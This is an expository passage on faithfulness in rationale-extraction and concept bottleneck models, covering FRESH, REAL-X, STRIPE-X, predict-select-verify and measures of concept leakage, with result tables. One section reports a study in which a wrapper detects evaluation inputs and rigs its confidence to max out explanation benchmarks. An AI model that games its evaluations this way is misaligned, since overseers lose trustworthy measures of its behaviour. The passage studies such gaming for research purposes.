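Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, stopped the two parts from adapting to each other. Their method, FRESH, works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts and compute an importance score for each word, for example from attention weights or gradients.
2. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring unbroken passage, up to a fixed length.
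3. Train a new classifier that only ever receives these excerpts.

The importance scores only determine what the new classifier receives, so they don't have to be faithful explanations of the first classifier. This avoids the dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions. The table gives F1 scores for the best variant of each method, all built on the language model BERT.

| Task | Text kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues | FRESH |
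|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Results of medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Whole film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Questions about a passage | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH's scores also vary much less between random starts. On sentences from film reviews, the older method scored between 0.47 and 0.84 over five random starts, while FRESH scored between 0.80 and 0.82.

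Separate training removes the incentive to develop a code, since the selector is finished before the predictor starts learning. (Models based on named concepts can also be trained jointly or separately.) But the excerpts still come from a classifier that has read the whole text and learned to predict the label. If that classifier favours different positions or kinds of words for different labels, the predictor can learn that pattern.

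Jacovi and Goldberg's position test suggests that some of the signal remains. On IMDB, the positions of the kept words were much less predictive of the decision for FRESH than for the jointly trained model. But on the medical trials, prediction from positions was at chance (33%) for the joint model and at 39% for FRESH. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot explain why the selector chose an excerpt or how the predictor uses it.

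They also asked people to classify film reviews from unbroken excerpts. People were right 92% of the time with excerpts from FRESH, 88% with excerpts from the older method, and 84% with random excerpts of the same length. Film reviews contain so much opinion that almost any passage is enough to classify them, so success on them is weak evidence that a selector has found the words that matter.

### A predictor trained on random selections

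The digit experiment suggests another remedy, which is to stop the predictor from using the choice of pixels as a clue to the label. In REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues train the predictor on random selections, keeping each feature with probability one half. A random selection contains no information about the label, so the predictor can learn only from the values of the selected features. The selector then learns to choose a small set of features from which this predictor can predict the label accurately.

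They use a predictor of the same kind, called EVAL-X, to check other methods' selections. For each method's selections, the table compares the accuracy of the method's own predictor on the digits with that of EVAL-X.

| Method | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

BASE-X is a control that copies most of REAL-X's training procedure but trains the selector and predictor jointly. Its much lower score under EVAL-X indicates that the random selections account for REAL-X's higher score. The researchers also trained all four methods to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. Two radiologists ranked the selections for 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X averaged a rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and the next-best method averaged 2.29.

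Random selections also help prevent the selector from omitting a switch feature, one that determines which other features are relevant. When a patient has chest pain, for example, an abnormal level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, makes a heart scan relevant to predicting death. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A jointly trained selector can show the heart scan and leave out troponin, because the predictor can use the choice of scan as a sign that the level was abnormal. The reader then can't see that troponin mattered. On three artificial datasets with a switch feature, REAL-X kept the switch every time, while the other methods kept it between 24% and 62% of the time. However, REAL-X also kept more irrelevant features than INVASE or BASE-X did.

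This remedy works well against arbitrary codes, but the selector still reads the whole input and can still make the decision itself. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give the example of a review that says "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." A selector can base its verdict on "not great" and then show "terrible", because that word more often indicates a bad review. A predictor trained on random selections would also classify "terrible" as negative, since the word alone doesn't show that it describes the reviewer's day. This is the same dominant-selector failure as deciding from "Iran" and showing "disappointed".

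### Penalising what the selector leaves behind

If a selector sends a code instead of showing the evidence, the evidence stays in the rest of the text. The remedy in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* is a third network that tries to predict the label from the leftover words. The selector pays a penalty of

max(0, E_kept − E_left + h),

where E_kept and E_left are the prediction errors from the kept and leftover words, and h is a fixed margin. The penalty disappears only when the leftovers are worse for prediction than the selection by at least h.

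The researchers tested this on beer reviews, where the selector kept eight words on average, and on classifying the relation between two things named in a sentence. They used the 2016 design and a variant in which the selector first receives a label predicted by a classifier that has read the full text. That variant makes it particularly easy for the selector to send the predictor a code.

| Selector | Beer: from selection | Beer: from leftovers | Relations: from selection | Relations: from leftovers |
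|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 design | 81.4% | 74.6% | 73.5% | 36.8% |
| 2016 design with penalty | 82.9% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 30.9% |
| Receives a label | 87.0% | 85.8% | 75.2% | 56.6% |
| Receives a label, with penalty | 85.3% | 73.6% | 76.2% | 29.1% |

The penalty matters most for the selector that receives a label. Without the penalty, the leftover words predicted the beer rating almost as well as the selected words did. Even with it, the leftover words predicted the rating correctly 73.6% of the time on a balanced two-class task, so a good deal of evidence remained outside the selection. Eight words may be too few to hold all the evidence.

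The penalty also can't prevent the one-word and two-word trick. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* points out that a selector can keep all the informative words and add the old signal to them. The unselected words are then useless for prediction, which satisfies the penalty, but the predictor can ignore everything except the signal. This is worse than the original trick because the extra words make the selection look convincing.

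### A formal test for encoding

The remedies so far rely on some idea of what a code looks like. Puli and colleagues define one in terms of probability. Let S be the set of positions that the selector chose, and let x_S = a mean that those positions hold the values a. The selection *encodes* the label if, for some selections that actually occur,

P(y | x_S = a, the selector chose S) ≠ P(y | x_S = a).

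In other words, knowing that the selector chose these words tells you something about the label beyond what the words themselves do.

They use a small example with three fair coins, *a*, *b* and *c*. When *c* is heads, the label has a 90% chance of matching *a*. When *c* is tails, it has a 90% chance of matching *b*. The selector shows *a* when *c* is heads and *b* when *c* is tails, and never shows *c*. Someone who sees only the value of *a* can predict the label with 70% accuracy. Knowing that the selector chose *a* raises this to 90%, because the choice reveals that *c* is heads.

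Some common tests miss this. ROAR, for example, checks how well a model can predict the label after the selection is removed. Here the two remaining coins reveal nothing about the label, so the selector gets a perfect score. The penalty on informative leftovers relies on the same idea and would miss this too.

EVAL-X does better, since Puli and colleagues proved that a selection with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But a selector limited to one coin can't reach that score, and among such selectors, EVAL-X gives the one that encodes a higher score than one that always shows c. This is a serious weakness because real selectors nearly always have a length limit. It also affects REAL-X, which trains its selector on a similar score with a length penalty.

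Their own test, STRIPE-X, uses the mutual information between the selector's choice and the label, given the values shown, which is zero exactly when the selection doesn't encode. They proved that STRIPE-X ranks every non-encoding method above every encoding one, and used it to detect encoding in a language model's explanations of the sentiment of film reviews.

A good selection must pass this test, but passing is far from sufficient. A selector that always shows the first word passes, because a constant choice carries no information. The definition also concerns how selections relate to the labels in the data, not what the predictor computes. For real texts, another trained network has to estimate the probabilities, and it will make errors.

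Builders should also be careful about training a system to do well on any such score. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, found two simple ways of encoding the label that get the best possible scores from EVAL-X. They also attacked two popular measures. *Comprehensiveness* is how much a model's confidence falls without the selected words, and *sufficiency* compares its confidence on the selected words alone with its confidence on the full text.

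Researchers wrapped a model in a program that detects whether the input is a complete text, only the words selected as evidence, or the text left after removing those words. The program leaves the model's predictions on complete texts unchanged. It sets the confidence in the original answer to one for the selected words and zero for the remaining text. On film reviews, this raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 for words chosen by attention. With the wrapper, even randomly chosen words had a higher combined score than any method without it. An honest developer wouldn't do this deliberately, but training that rewards these scores could push a model towards similar behaviour.

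### Judging each sentence alone

All the remedies above keep a selector that reads the whole text and then passes something on. In *Why do you think that?*, Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020) removed that selector. Their model pairs each sentence of a document with the question or claim and reads each pair separately. It computes a prediction and a confidence for each sentence, and the final answer is the prediction with the highest confidence.

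This design prevents the hidden message because the same network computes both the confidence and the prediction without seeing the other sentences. The chosen sentence would give the same prediction if it were the only one in the document. The researchers note that the reader still can't tell which words within the sentence mattered.

The model checked claims against Wikipedia articles with 90.1% accuracy, compared with 90.2% for an ordinary BERT classifier that read the whole article. In 72% of cases, the model gave the right answer and chose a sentence that people had marked as evidence. On film reviews, however, its accuracy was only 60.6%, while the ordinary classifier's was 90.1%. Reviews usually contain both praise and criticism, so one confident sentence may suggest the wrong verdict. The small number of training reviews probably contributed too.

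The design therefore suits tasks that one sentence can settle, such as finding a statement that refutes a claim. It is a poor fit when the answer depends on weighing the whole text.

### Predicting first and verifying the evidence

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. They argue that readers interpret a highlighted passage in one of two ways. They may take it for a summary that somebody made before deciding, or for evidence that somebody collected in support of a decision. A select-then-predict model presents its selection as a summary, but a selector that has learned the task can decide first, so the model can't guarantee this. Their alternative, *predict-select-verify*, openly offers evidence:

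1. The predictor classifies the full text.
2. The selector chooses some words.
3. The predictor classifies those words alone, and the system accepts them only if the answer is the same.

The selector can't influence the decision because the predictor has already made it. The advantage is that accuracy is the same as for an ordinary classifier. By contrast, FRESH made 90% more errors on sentences from film reviews than a comparable model reading the full text.

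*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* objects that a model trained on complete sentences may behave arbitrarily when given fragments, which would make the check meaningless. Jacovi and Goldberg partly answer this by including randomly shortened texts in training. Because many different selections from the same text can pass the check, they also require the selection to help explain why the model chose this class over a particular alternative.

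The larger drawback is that changing the selection can make the verification fail but no longer changes the original answer. Passing the check also doesn't show that the selected words caused the decision. Suppose the predictor classifies the Iran review as negative because of the word "Iran", but would also classify the single word "disappointed" as negative. Selecting "disappointed" would pass the check, and the reader wouldn't learn that "Iran" caused the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg promise only that the highlighted text supports the decision, not that it is a complete account of the evidence. That is useful to someone who wants grounds for accepting or disputing an answer, but much less useful to someone looking for hidden bias in the model.

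### When no excerpt is enough

Every bottleneck in this family relies on the assumption that some short excerpt contains what the predictor needs. This is often reasonable for finding a fact or judging a review, but it often fails for questions that need background knowledge, because the missing step isn't in the text.

*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) discusses a question about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. The options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". Highlighting "hamburger with friends" doesn't explain why "have fun" is correct, because the reader still has to know that such meals are usually enjoyable. The question doesn't state this, so a person explaining the answer would have to write it in a new sentence.

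Even written explanations may not contain enough information to predict the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained one model to answer from explanations people wrote, and another to answer from the same explanations plus the original input. Both were versions of T5, a language model with 220 million parameters.

| Dataset | Explanation only | Explanation and input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
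| Whether one sentence follows from another | 97.7% | 98.7% | 1.1 points |
| Everyday questions, three options | 84.8% | 90.4% | 5.6 points |
| Everyday questions, five options | 68.6% | 80.8% | 12.2 points |

The difference is small for the first dataset, probably because its creators had told people to write explanations that make sense on their own. For the everyday questions, the explanations were clearly not enough. The experiment didn't test excerpts, but they would probably do no better, because they can't add missing knowledge as written explanations can.

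In a task like this, there may be no excerpt whose content determines the answer. Training can then reduce the error by encoding the answer in the selection in some other way. The builder can make this less likely by also giving the predictor the original question, but the question then becomes a side channel.

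## Building a concept bottleneck and measuring what it leaks

If no excerpt of the input contains what the predictor needs, a builder can instead choose in advance the facts that will make up the explanation. A radiologist who grades arthritis from a knee X-ray looks for bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. A *concept bottleneck model* can grade X-rays from a fixed list of such properties, called concepts, as the bird classifier names species from its attributes.

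### Two losses and three ways to train

Koh and colleagues make such a model by resizing one layer of an ordinary image network to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty, or loss, that pushes each unit towards the value of its concept. The network up to this layer is the selector, often called the concept encoder, and the rest is the predictor, or label predictor. Training requires images labelled with both the concepts and the answer, but the trained model needs only the image.

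Write g(x) for the selector's scores on image x, f for the predictor, c for the true concepts and y for the right answer. The concept loss L_C measures how far each score is from its true concept, and the task loss L_Y measures how far the predictor's answer is from y. There are three ways to use them:

1. In *independent* training, the selector learns to minimise L_C, and the predictor learns to minimise L_Y from the true concepts. The predictor receives the selector's scores only after training.
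2. In *sequential* training, the selector learns first, in the same way. The predictor then learns from the selector's scores.
3. In *joint* training, both parts learn together by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ), where λ sets the weight of the concept loss.

Only joint training lets the task loss change the selector. When λ is near 0, joint training produces an ordinary network whose units need not match any concept. When λ is very large, it is close to sequential training.

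Koh and colleagues tested all three on the bird photographs and on 36,369 knee X-rays. The X-ray models scored ten concepts and predicted a grade from 0 to 3. The table gives the typical size of the error in that grade (the root mean square error) and the percentage of birds assigned to the wrong species.

| Model | Knee X-rays | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
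| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

These results were encouraging in 2020 because earlier concept models had performed much worse than ordinary networks. On the X-rays, a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data matched the ordinary network trained on all of it. The researchers also pasted the birds onto backgrounds that indicated the species in training but not in testing. The concept models misidentified 48% to 50% of these birds, compared with 63% for the ordinary network.

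### Correcting a concept

To test interventions, Koh and colleagues simulated an expert who always knows the true value of a concept. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When the expert corrected all ten, the independent model did best, although it had been slightly worse than the others before any correction. Its predictor was trained on true concept values, the kind the expert supplies, while the other two predictors were trained on the selector's scores, which have a different distribution.

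Corrections can also make predictions worse. In a joint X-ray model with λ set to only 0.01, replacing all the scores with the true concepts slightly increased the error.

For each yes/no concept in the bird models, the selector computes an unbounded number, the *logit*, which a standard formula converts to a probability between 0 and 1. The sequential and joint predictors received the logits, which made concepts harder to correct because no particular logit corresponds to "yes" or "no". The researchers therefore used the 95th percentile of the training logits for "yes" and the 5th for "no". When a joint model's predictor received probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the model's error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

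Correcting several groups of bird concepts, such as all those about wing colour, improved accuracy substantially. But Koh and colleagues call these results optimistic, because their expert never makes mistakes and supplies the majority-vote labels, so each correction also passes on some information about the species.

High accuracy did not guarantee that corrections would work. Replacing the X-ray predictor with a simpler, linear one left the accuracy on both concepts and grades about the same but made corrections less effective, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

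### A correct concept that gives away the answer

Leakage is one way a model can be accurate and still respond badly to corrections. Suppose a model distinguishes two equally common bird species using only the concept "has feathers". Every bird has feathers, so the concept carries 0 bits about the species. But the selector scores every bird of the first species 0.61 and every bird of the second 0.69. Both scores count as "yes", so the concept prediction is always correct, yet the score carries the full 1 bit needed to identify the species. A predictor that splits the scores at 0.65 is always right.

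Rounding the scores removes the leak. Both become 1, and the predictor can only guess.

Weighting the concept loss more heavily does not necessarily remove the leak. For a concept that is true, the usual loss is −ln(score), which averages 0.43 for the scores above. If training pushes those scores up to 0.98 and 0.99, the average loss falls to 0.015, but the two species still get different scores, so the leak is still a full bit.

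Suppose a birder sees the score of 0.61, knows the bird has feathers, and sets the score to 1. This is above the dividing line, so the model names the second species. If the birder does this for every bird, the model's accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, even though each correction is true.

The excess is *task leakage*: the score Ĉᵢ for concept i reveals more about the label Y than the true concept Cᵢ does, or I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish this from *inter-concept leakage*, in which the score for one concept reveals too much about another:

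I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).

The comparison with the true concepts matters because real concepts overlap. Birds with black wings often have black tails, so even an accurate wing score will carry some information about the tail. Only information beyond this overlap counts as leakage. Leakage can help a model compensate for a wrong tail score, but it also means that the wing score no longer describes just the wings.

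### Concepts that should not have been enough

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for task leakage by training knee X-ray models with only one of the ten concepts at a time. They compared each model with a predictor that received the true value of the same concept. The table gives the error in the predicted grade.

| Model | One concept (lowest to highest error) | All ten concepts |
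|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model did nearly as well with one concept as with ten. Predicting the grade from the tenth concept alone gave an error of 0.80 with the concept's true value and 0.44 with the joint model's score for it. That score evidently contained a prediction of the grade. With all ten concepts, the joint and sequential models had the same error, so the usual comparison of accuracy would not have shown any difference between them.

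Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score. The maps covered the whole bird for "wing pattern" and missed the leg for "leg colour". This happened with independent training too. The researchers caution that saliency methods may not suit concept models, but the maps are consistent with the later finding that wing scores are often based on the bird's head.

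They suggested that independent training might be the only way to get concepts that work as intended. The sequential models in the table look nearly as good, but Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that a selector can leak the answer even if it has never been trained on it.

The task was to say whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. The model had two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false and carried no information. The selector was trained first, without the odd/even labels, and the predictor was then trained on the selector's two probabilities. The predictor was right 69% of the time, whereas the true concepts would have allowed only 50%.

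This is the feathers example with a real network. Mahinpei and colleagues explain that the probability of "is a 4" depends on how far the image lies from the selector's boundary between 4s and other digits, so it varies with the shape of the digit. The score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction in which the images varied most, and that direction alone could distinguish odd from even digits 86% of the time. Nothing rewarded the selector for leaking, but its scores varied from digit to digit, and the predictor used the differences.

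Leakage occurs even when the concepts are meaningless. When the researchers defined concepts by drawing random boundaries through the space of images, the probabilities still leaked, and using more of these concepts increased the leakage.

Leaving out a concept that the task requires makes leakage worse. In another experiment, the label was positive if at least two of three independent yes/no concepts were true, but the model had units for only two of them. The performance measure was AUC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. The true values of those two concepts allow an AUC of at most 0.875, because a quarter of the comparisons are ties between cases in which exactly one of the two is true. The joint model reached 0.999. Each of its two scores predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding an unlabelled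 unit for the missing concept did not reliably keep information about it out of the other two units.

Mahinpei and colleagues warn that if a model's score for "increased tremors" predicts Parkinson's disease well, a doctor can't conclude that tremors themselves do, because the score may contain other information that predicts the disease.

### Measuring the excess information

Parisini and colleagues turn the two kinds of leakage into scores between 0 and 1. The *concepts-task leakage* score for concept i is

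CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y)),

where H(Y) is the entropy of the label, the number of bits needed on average to identify it. In the feathers example, CTL is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, the highest possible value.

The *interconcept leakage* score for a pair of concepts is

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) / √(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) / √(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ))).

This measure differs slightly from the definition of inter-concept leakage above because it compares two learned scores, rather than a learned score and a true concept. Two scores that both contain the answer will predict each other, so task leakage can also raise ICL.

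To compute the scores, a builder needs test images with known concepts and labels:

1. Run the model on the images and record its score for each concept.
2. Estimate how much each score reveals about the label and about every other score. Parisini and colleagues use a method based on the distances between neighbouring data points.
3. Subtract the corresponding amounts for the true concepts, and count negative results as zero.
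4. Average the results over all concepts for CTL and over all pairs for ICL.

One model leaks more than another if one of its two averages is clearly higher and the other is not lower. If one average is higher and the other is lower, the method cannot rank the two models.

In one comparison, researchers trained two joint models to classify pictures of three-dimensional shapes, one with λ at 0.1 and the other at 0.01. Both predicted every concept and every class correctly. When the researchers replaced all the concept scores with the true concepts, the first model's class accuracy stayed at 100%, but the second's dropped by 67 percentage points. CTL and ICL were both higher for the second model, so they detected a problem that the original concept and class accuracies did not show.

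Across eight datasets, the correlation with this kind of drop ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL and from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL. Both measures were close to zero for models that pass only rounded concepts to the predictor. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, was well above zero for these models and correlated more weakly with the drop on most datasets.

A builder could also measure how much accuracy falls when concepts are corrected to their true values. Parisini and colleagues regard such a fall as proof of leakage in an ordinary concept bottleneck, but good accuracy after corrections doesn't rule leakage out. It is even less informative in concept embedding models, which have two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and are usually trained with corrected concepts. On the birds dataset and one artificial dataset, the vector for the correct value contained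 more information about the answer than the vector for the wrong value. A correction can therefore improve accuracy by selecting the vector that leaks more.

Low CTL and ICL show that individual scores and pairs of scores carry little excess information, but these measures can miss information spread over several scores. Suppose two scores each contain one bit that looks random, and the answer is "yes" when the bits differ. Neither score alone reveals anything about the answer or predicts the other score, so CTL and ICL are both zero. A predictor given both scores can still work out the answer. CTL can also be zero when a score loses some of the information that its concept should carry and picks up an equal amount that it shouldn't.

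Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use a measure that avoids both problems, at least in principle:

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C).

This leakage is the information that the scores together add about the label when all the true concepts are already known. The researchers estimate it by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, then comparing how well each predicts the label. On artificial data in which they controlled the leakage, the estimate mostly rose and fell with it. However, the results depended on the type of classifier, and some estimates were negative, although the true value cannot be.

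All these measures need good concept labels. The majority-vote bird labels are a particularly poor choice because, as Saralajew and colleagues point out, each species has a unique combination of 112 yes/no values. The combination determines the species, so H(Y | C) is zero, and the measure used by Makonnen and colleagues must be zero for any model, however much its scores leak. CTL can still detect leakage in this case because it compares each score with only one concept.

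### What makes a model leak

Parisini and colleagues used their scores to test four causes of leakage. The first is giving the concept loss too little weight. Leakage fell as they raised this weight, λ, but levelled off above zero. Very high values could also reduce accuracy. On one artificial dataset, only three of five training runs reached 90% accuracy once λ was 10 or more.

A second cause of leakage is that a score can carry more information than its concept needs. A yes/no concept needs only two values, but a probability can take any value between 0 and 1, and a logit can take any real value. Models that passed on logits leaked more than models that passed on probabilities, even with the best choice of λ. The vectors in concept embedding models can carry far more information still.

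Third, the list of concepts may leave out something the task requires. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy image. Its concepts describe the tumour sample, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the model can infer this from the image, it may encode it in a concept such as tumour grade. If a doctor then corrects the grade, the recommendation will change for reasons unrelated to the grade. In the experiments, removing concepts from five datasets increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

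The fourth cause is a predictor that is too simple. Builders often choose a linear predictor because people can read its weights. If the answer depends on a combination of concepts that a linear formula can't express, the selector may compute the combination and put the result into its scores, which makes the concepts harder to trust. This leakage happened in seven of nine comparisons, and a heavier concept loss generally didn't prevent it.

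Saralajew and colleagues identify another cause of leakage, specific to images. Most networks compute every concept from the whole picture, so a score for the beak can draw on the tail or the background. When they restricted each score to a small patch, a separate classifier's accuracy at identifying the species from the scores fell from 72% to 43%. Using the annotators' own answers for each photograph gives about 37%. Training the model jointly on concepts and species raised species accuracy again but made the concepts less accurate.

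A builder can check for two of these causes before training a selector. Parisini and colleagues advise training several predictors on the true concepts, starting with a linear one. If only the more complex predictors do well, a linear predictor will encourage leakage. If none is accurate enough, the list of concepts is incomplete, and they recommend against using a concept bottleneck for the task unless more labelled concepts are available.

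### Concepts that another model has labelled

Concept labels are expensive, so builders often obtain them from a vision-language model, which relates images to text. Some prompt the model to label each concept as present or absent. Others use CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a phrase such as "black wings", and train the selector to reproduce these scores.

In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) measured leakage in such models with a score based on performance gaps. The score relies on the fact that concepts unrelated to the answer shouldn't help predict it.

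1. Sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, weakest first.
2. Take the first concept and train two simple linear classifiers to predict the answer, one from its true values and one from the model's scores.
3. Subtract the first classifier's F1 from the second's, and count a negative gap as zero.
4. Repeat with the first two concepts, the first three and so on, up to the full list.
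5. Average the gaps and divide by the largest average possible.

With three concepts, for example, the classifiers might reach F1 scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 from the true values and 0.8, 0.8 and 0.85 from the model's scores. The gaps are 0.3, 0.2 and 0, since the negative third gap counts as 0, and they average 0.167. F1 can't exceed 1, so the largest possible average gap over the true-value scores is 0.333, and the leakage score is 0.167 / 0.333 = 0.5.

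The researchers tested five models on three tasks: predicting the recorded gender of celebrities from 39 other attributes, detecting a red pill-shaped object in artificial scenes, and identifying the birds.

| Source of the concept labels | Faces | Scenes | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own labels | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| CLIP scores, used directly (LaBo) | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| CLIP scores, learned by a selector (label-free model) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
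| An object detector guided by text (VLG-CBM) | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Yes/no answers from LLaVA | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Machine labels often came with much more leakage, but not consistently, and the ordinary model also leaked considerably on faces. The clearest warning comes from the label-free model, which detected the red pill in the artificial scenes almost as well as the ordinary model (F1 of 0.96 versus 0.99) but scored only 0.31 for concept accuracy, compared with the ordinary model's 0.99. A builder who checked only the final answers would think both models worked.

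A low leakage score can mean that the concepts are useless. The detector-based model scored only 0.06 on the scenes, but its answers were close to random, so it had little information to leak. The bird leakage scores are hard to interpret because Parisini and colleagues' classifiers named every species correctly from the true values of the 112 concepts, while none of the models here had an F1 above 0.69. When the true concepts do so well, the gaps are mostly negative and count as zero. The low leakage scores therefore don't conflict with the other evidence that the bird concept scores contain extra information about the species. The test can also miss codes that a linear classifier can't read.

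The vision-language models in this study were fairly small, and Debole and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones might label more accurately. But even a score trained on perfect labels can leak, as the feathers example shows.

### Training on shuffled labels

The digit experiment suggests a more general test, which is to make the concept labels meaningless and see whether the model still works. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, does this as follows:

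1. Shuffle the sets of concept labels among the training images. Each image now has another image's concepts but keeps its own answer.
2. Retrain the model from scratch with the same settings.
3. Measure how often it gives the right answer on ordinary test images.

The shuffled labels still occur in the usual combinations, but they are unrelated to the image. A model that relies on what its concepts mean should therefore do no better than chance.

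Park used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, with 892 concepts labelled by CLIP. Random guessing would score 1%. A model that passes only yes/no concepts to the predictor scored 1.0%, as did Park's own model, which also uses yes/no concepts but learns which ones tend to occur together. The stochastic concept bottleneck, a related model that represents these links differently, scored 5.0%.

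The label-free model scored 65.3%, compared to 64.8% with the real labels, so its accuracy didn't depend on the concepts meaning anything. This is probably because 892 arbitrary combinations of image features preserve most of the information in the image, much like the random concepts that Mahinpei and colleagues tried. The label-free method normally filters out concepts that it can't predict well. Park had to switch this filter off for the test because it would have discarded every concept. With real labels, though, the filter doesn't stop the remaining concepts from leaking.

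A second test on models trained with the real labels supports this. Park replaced the models' concept values with the true ones, which should raise accuracy if the predictor uses the concepts' meaning. On CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten categories and 143 concepts, correcting 50 randomly chosen concepts raised the yes/no model's accuracy from 86.8% to 89.3% but lowered the label-free model's from 86.7% to 77.8%.

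A chance-level score on the shuffled labels shows that this design, trained this way, doesn't pass the answer through meaningless concepts. It is weaker evidence about the model a builder plans to use, because the test requires training a new one. Shuffling also breaks any link between the labels and the answer in the original data. For example, once the majority-vote bird labels are shuffled, a selector can no longer predict them by recognising the species first. A yes/no model could therefore score at chance on the shuffled labels but, when trained on the real ones, still predict the wing labels from the bird's head.

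## Closing the leaks or allowing them on purpose

A model that passes on only accurate yes/no concepts can be no better than its list of concepts allows. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) sorted pictures of clothing into ten equally common classes using eight concepts, such as "tops" and "shoes". The concepts distinguish trousers, dresses, coats and bags, but T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all have the same concepts, and so do sandals, sneakers and ankle boots. Someone who knows only the true concepts has to guess within each group of three, and so will be right for all pictures in four classes and a third of those in the other six, or 60% overall.

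On this task, an ordinary network reached 92.7% and an ordinary concept bottleneck reached 91.2%, about 31 points more than its concepts can account for. Someone building a concept bottleneck can either close the leaks and accept the 60% ceiling, or let other information through and accept that the concepts no longer explain every answer.

Most builders face this choice. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept lists are normally incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A list is incomplete when the input X contains information about the answer Y that the true concepts C do not, or I(Y; X | C) > 0. Asking another model to propose the concepts doesn't solve this problem, since the resulting bottlenecks still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

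### Passing on only yes or no

The most direct way to close the leaks is to round the scores. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, call yes/no values *hard* concepts and probabilities *soft* ones. They use independent training, so the predictor learns only from true yes/no values. To classify a new input, the program draws 200 sets of yes/no values according to the selector's probabilities, runs the predictor on each set and averages the results. The average still depends on the exact probabilities, but the predictor had no chance to learn a code in the decimals during training.

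Hard models are often less accurate than soft ones even when the list is complete, because they usually draw each concept separately. Suppose the selector gives an animal a 50% chance of having fur and a 50% chance of having scales. A quarter of the draws will have both and another quarter neither, even though the training data contained no such animals. A soft predictor can learn what two scores of 0.5 mean because it receives the scores rather than the draws.

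Havasi and colleagues therefore predict the concepts one after another, feeding each sampled value into the next prediction. Once the model has sampled "fur", the probability of "scales" drops to almost zero.

Correcting a concept should also affect concepts earlier in the order, so the program weights each draw by the probability the selector gave the corrected value. Suppose an expert sets "scales" to yes. If the selector gave scales a probability of 0.01 in draws with fur and 0.99 in draws without it, each draw without fur counts 99 times as much as one with fur.

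They tested this on the bird photographs and on hospital records. On the records, the model predicted a score from 0 to 15, used to warn of a patient's decline, from 22 concepts such as "severe fever". The table shows how often each model got all the concepts right at once and how often it got the answer right.

| Model | Birds: all concepts | Birds: species | Patients: all concepts | Patients: score |
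|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% | 35.6% | 48.0% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% | 32.1% | 47.9% |
| Hard, separate concepts | 68.0% | 79.5% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
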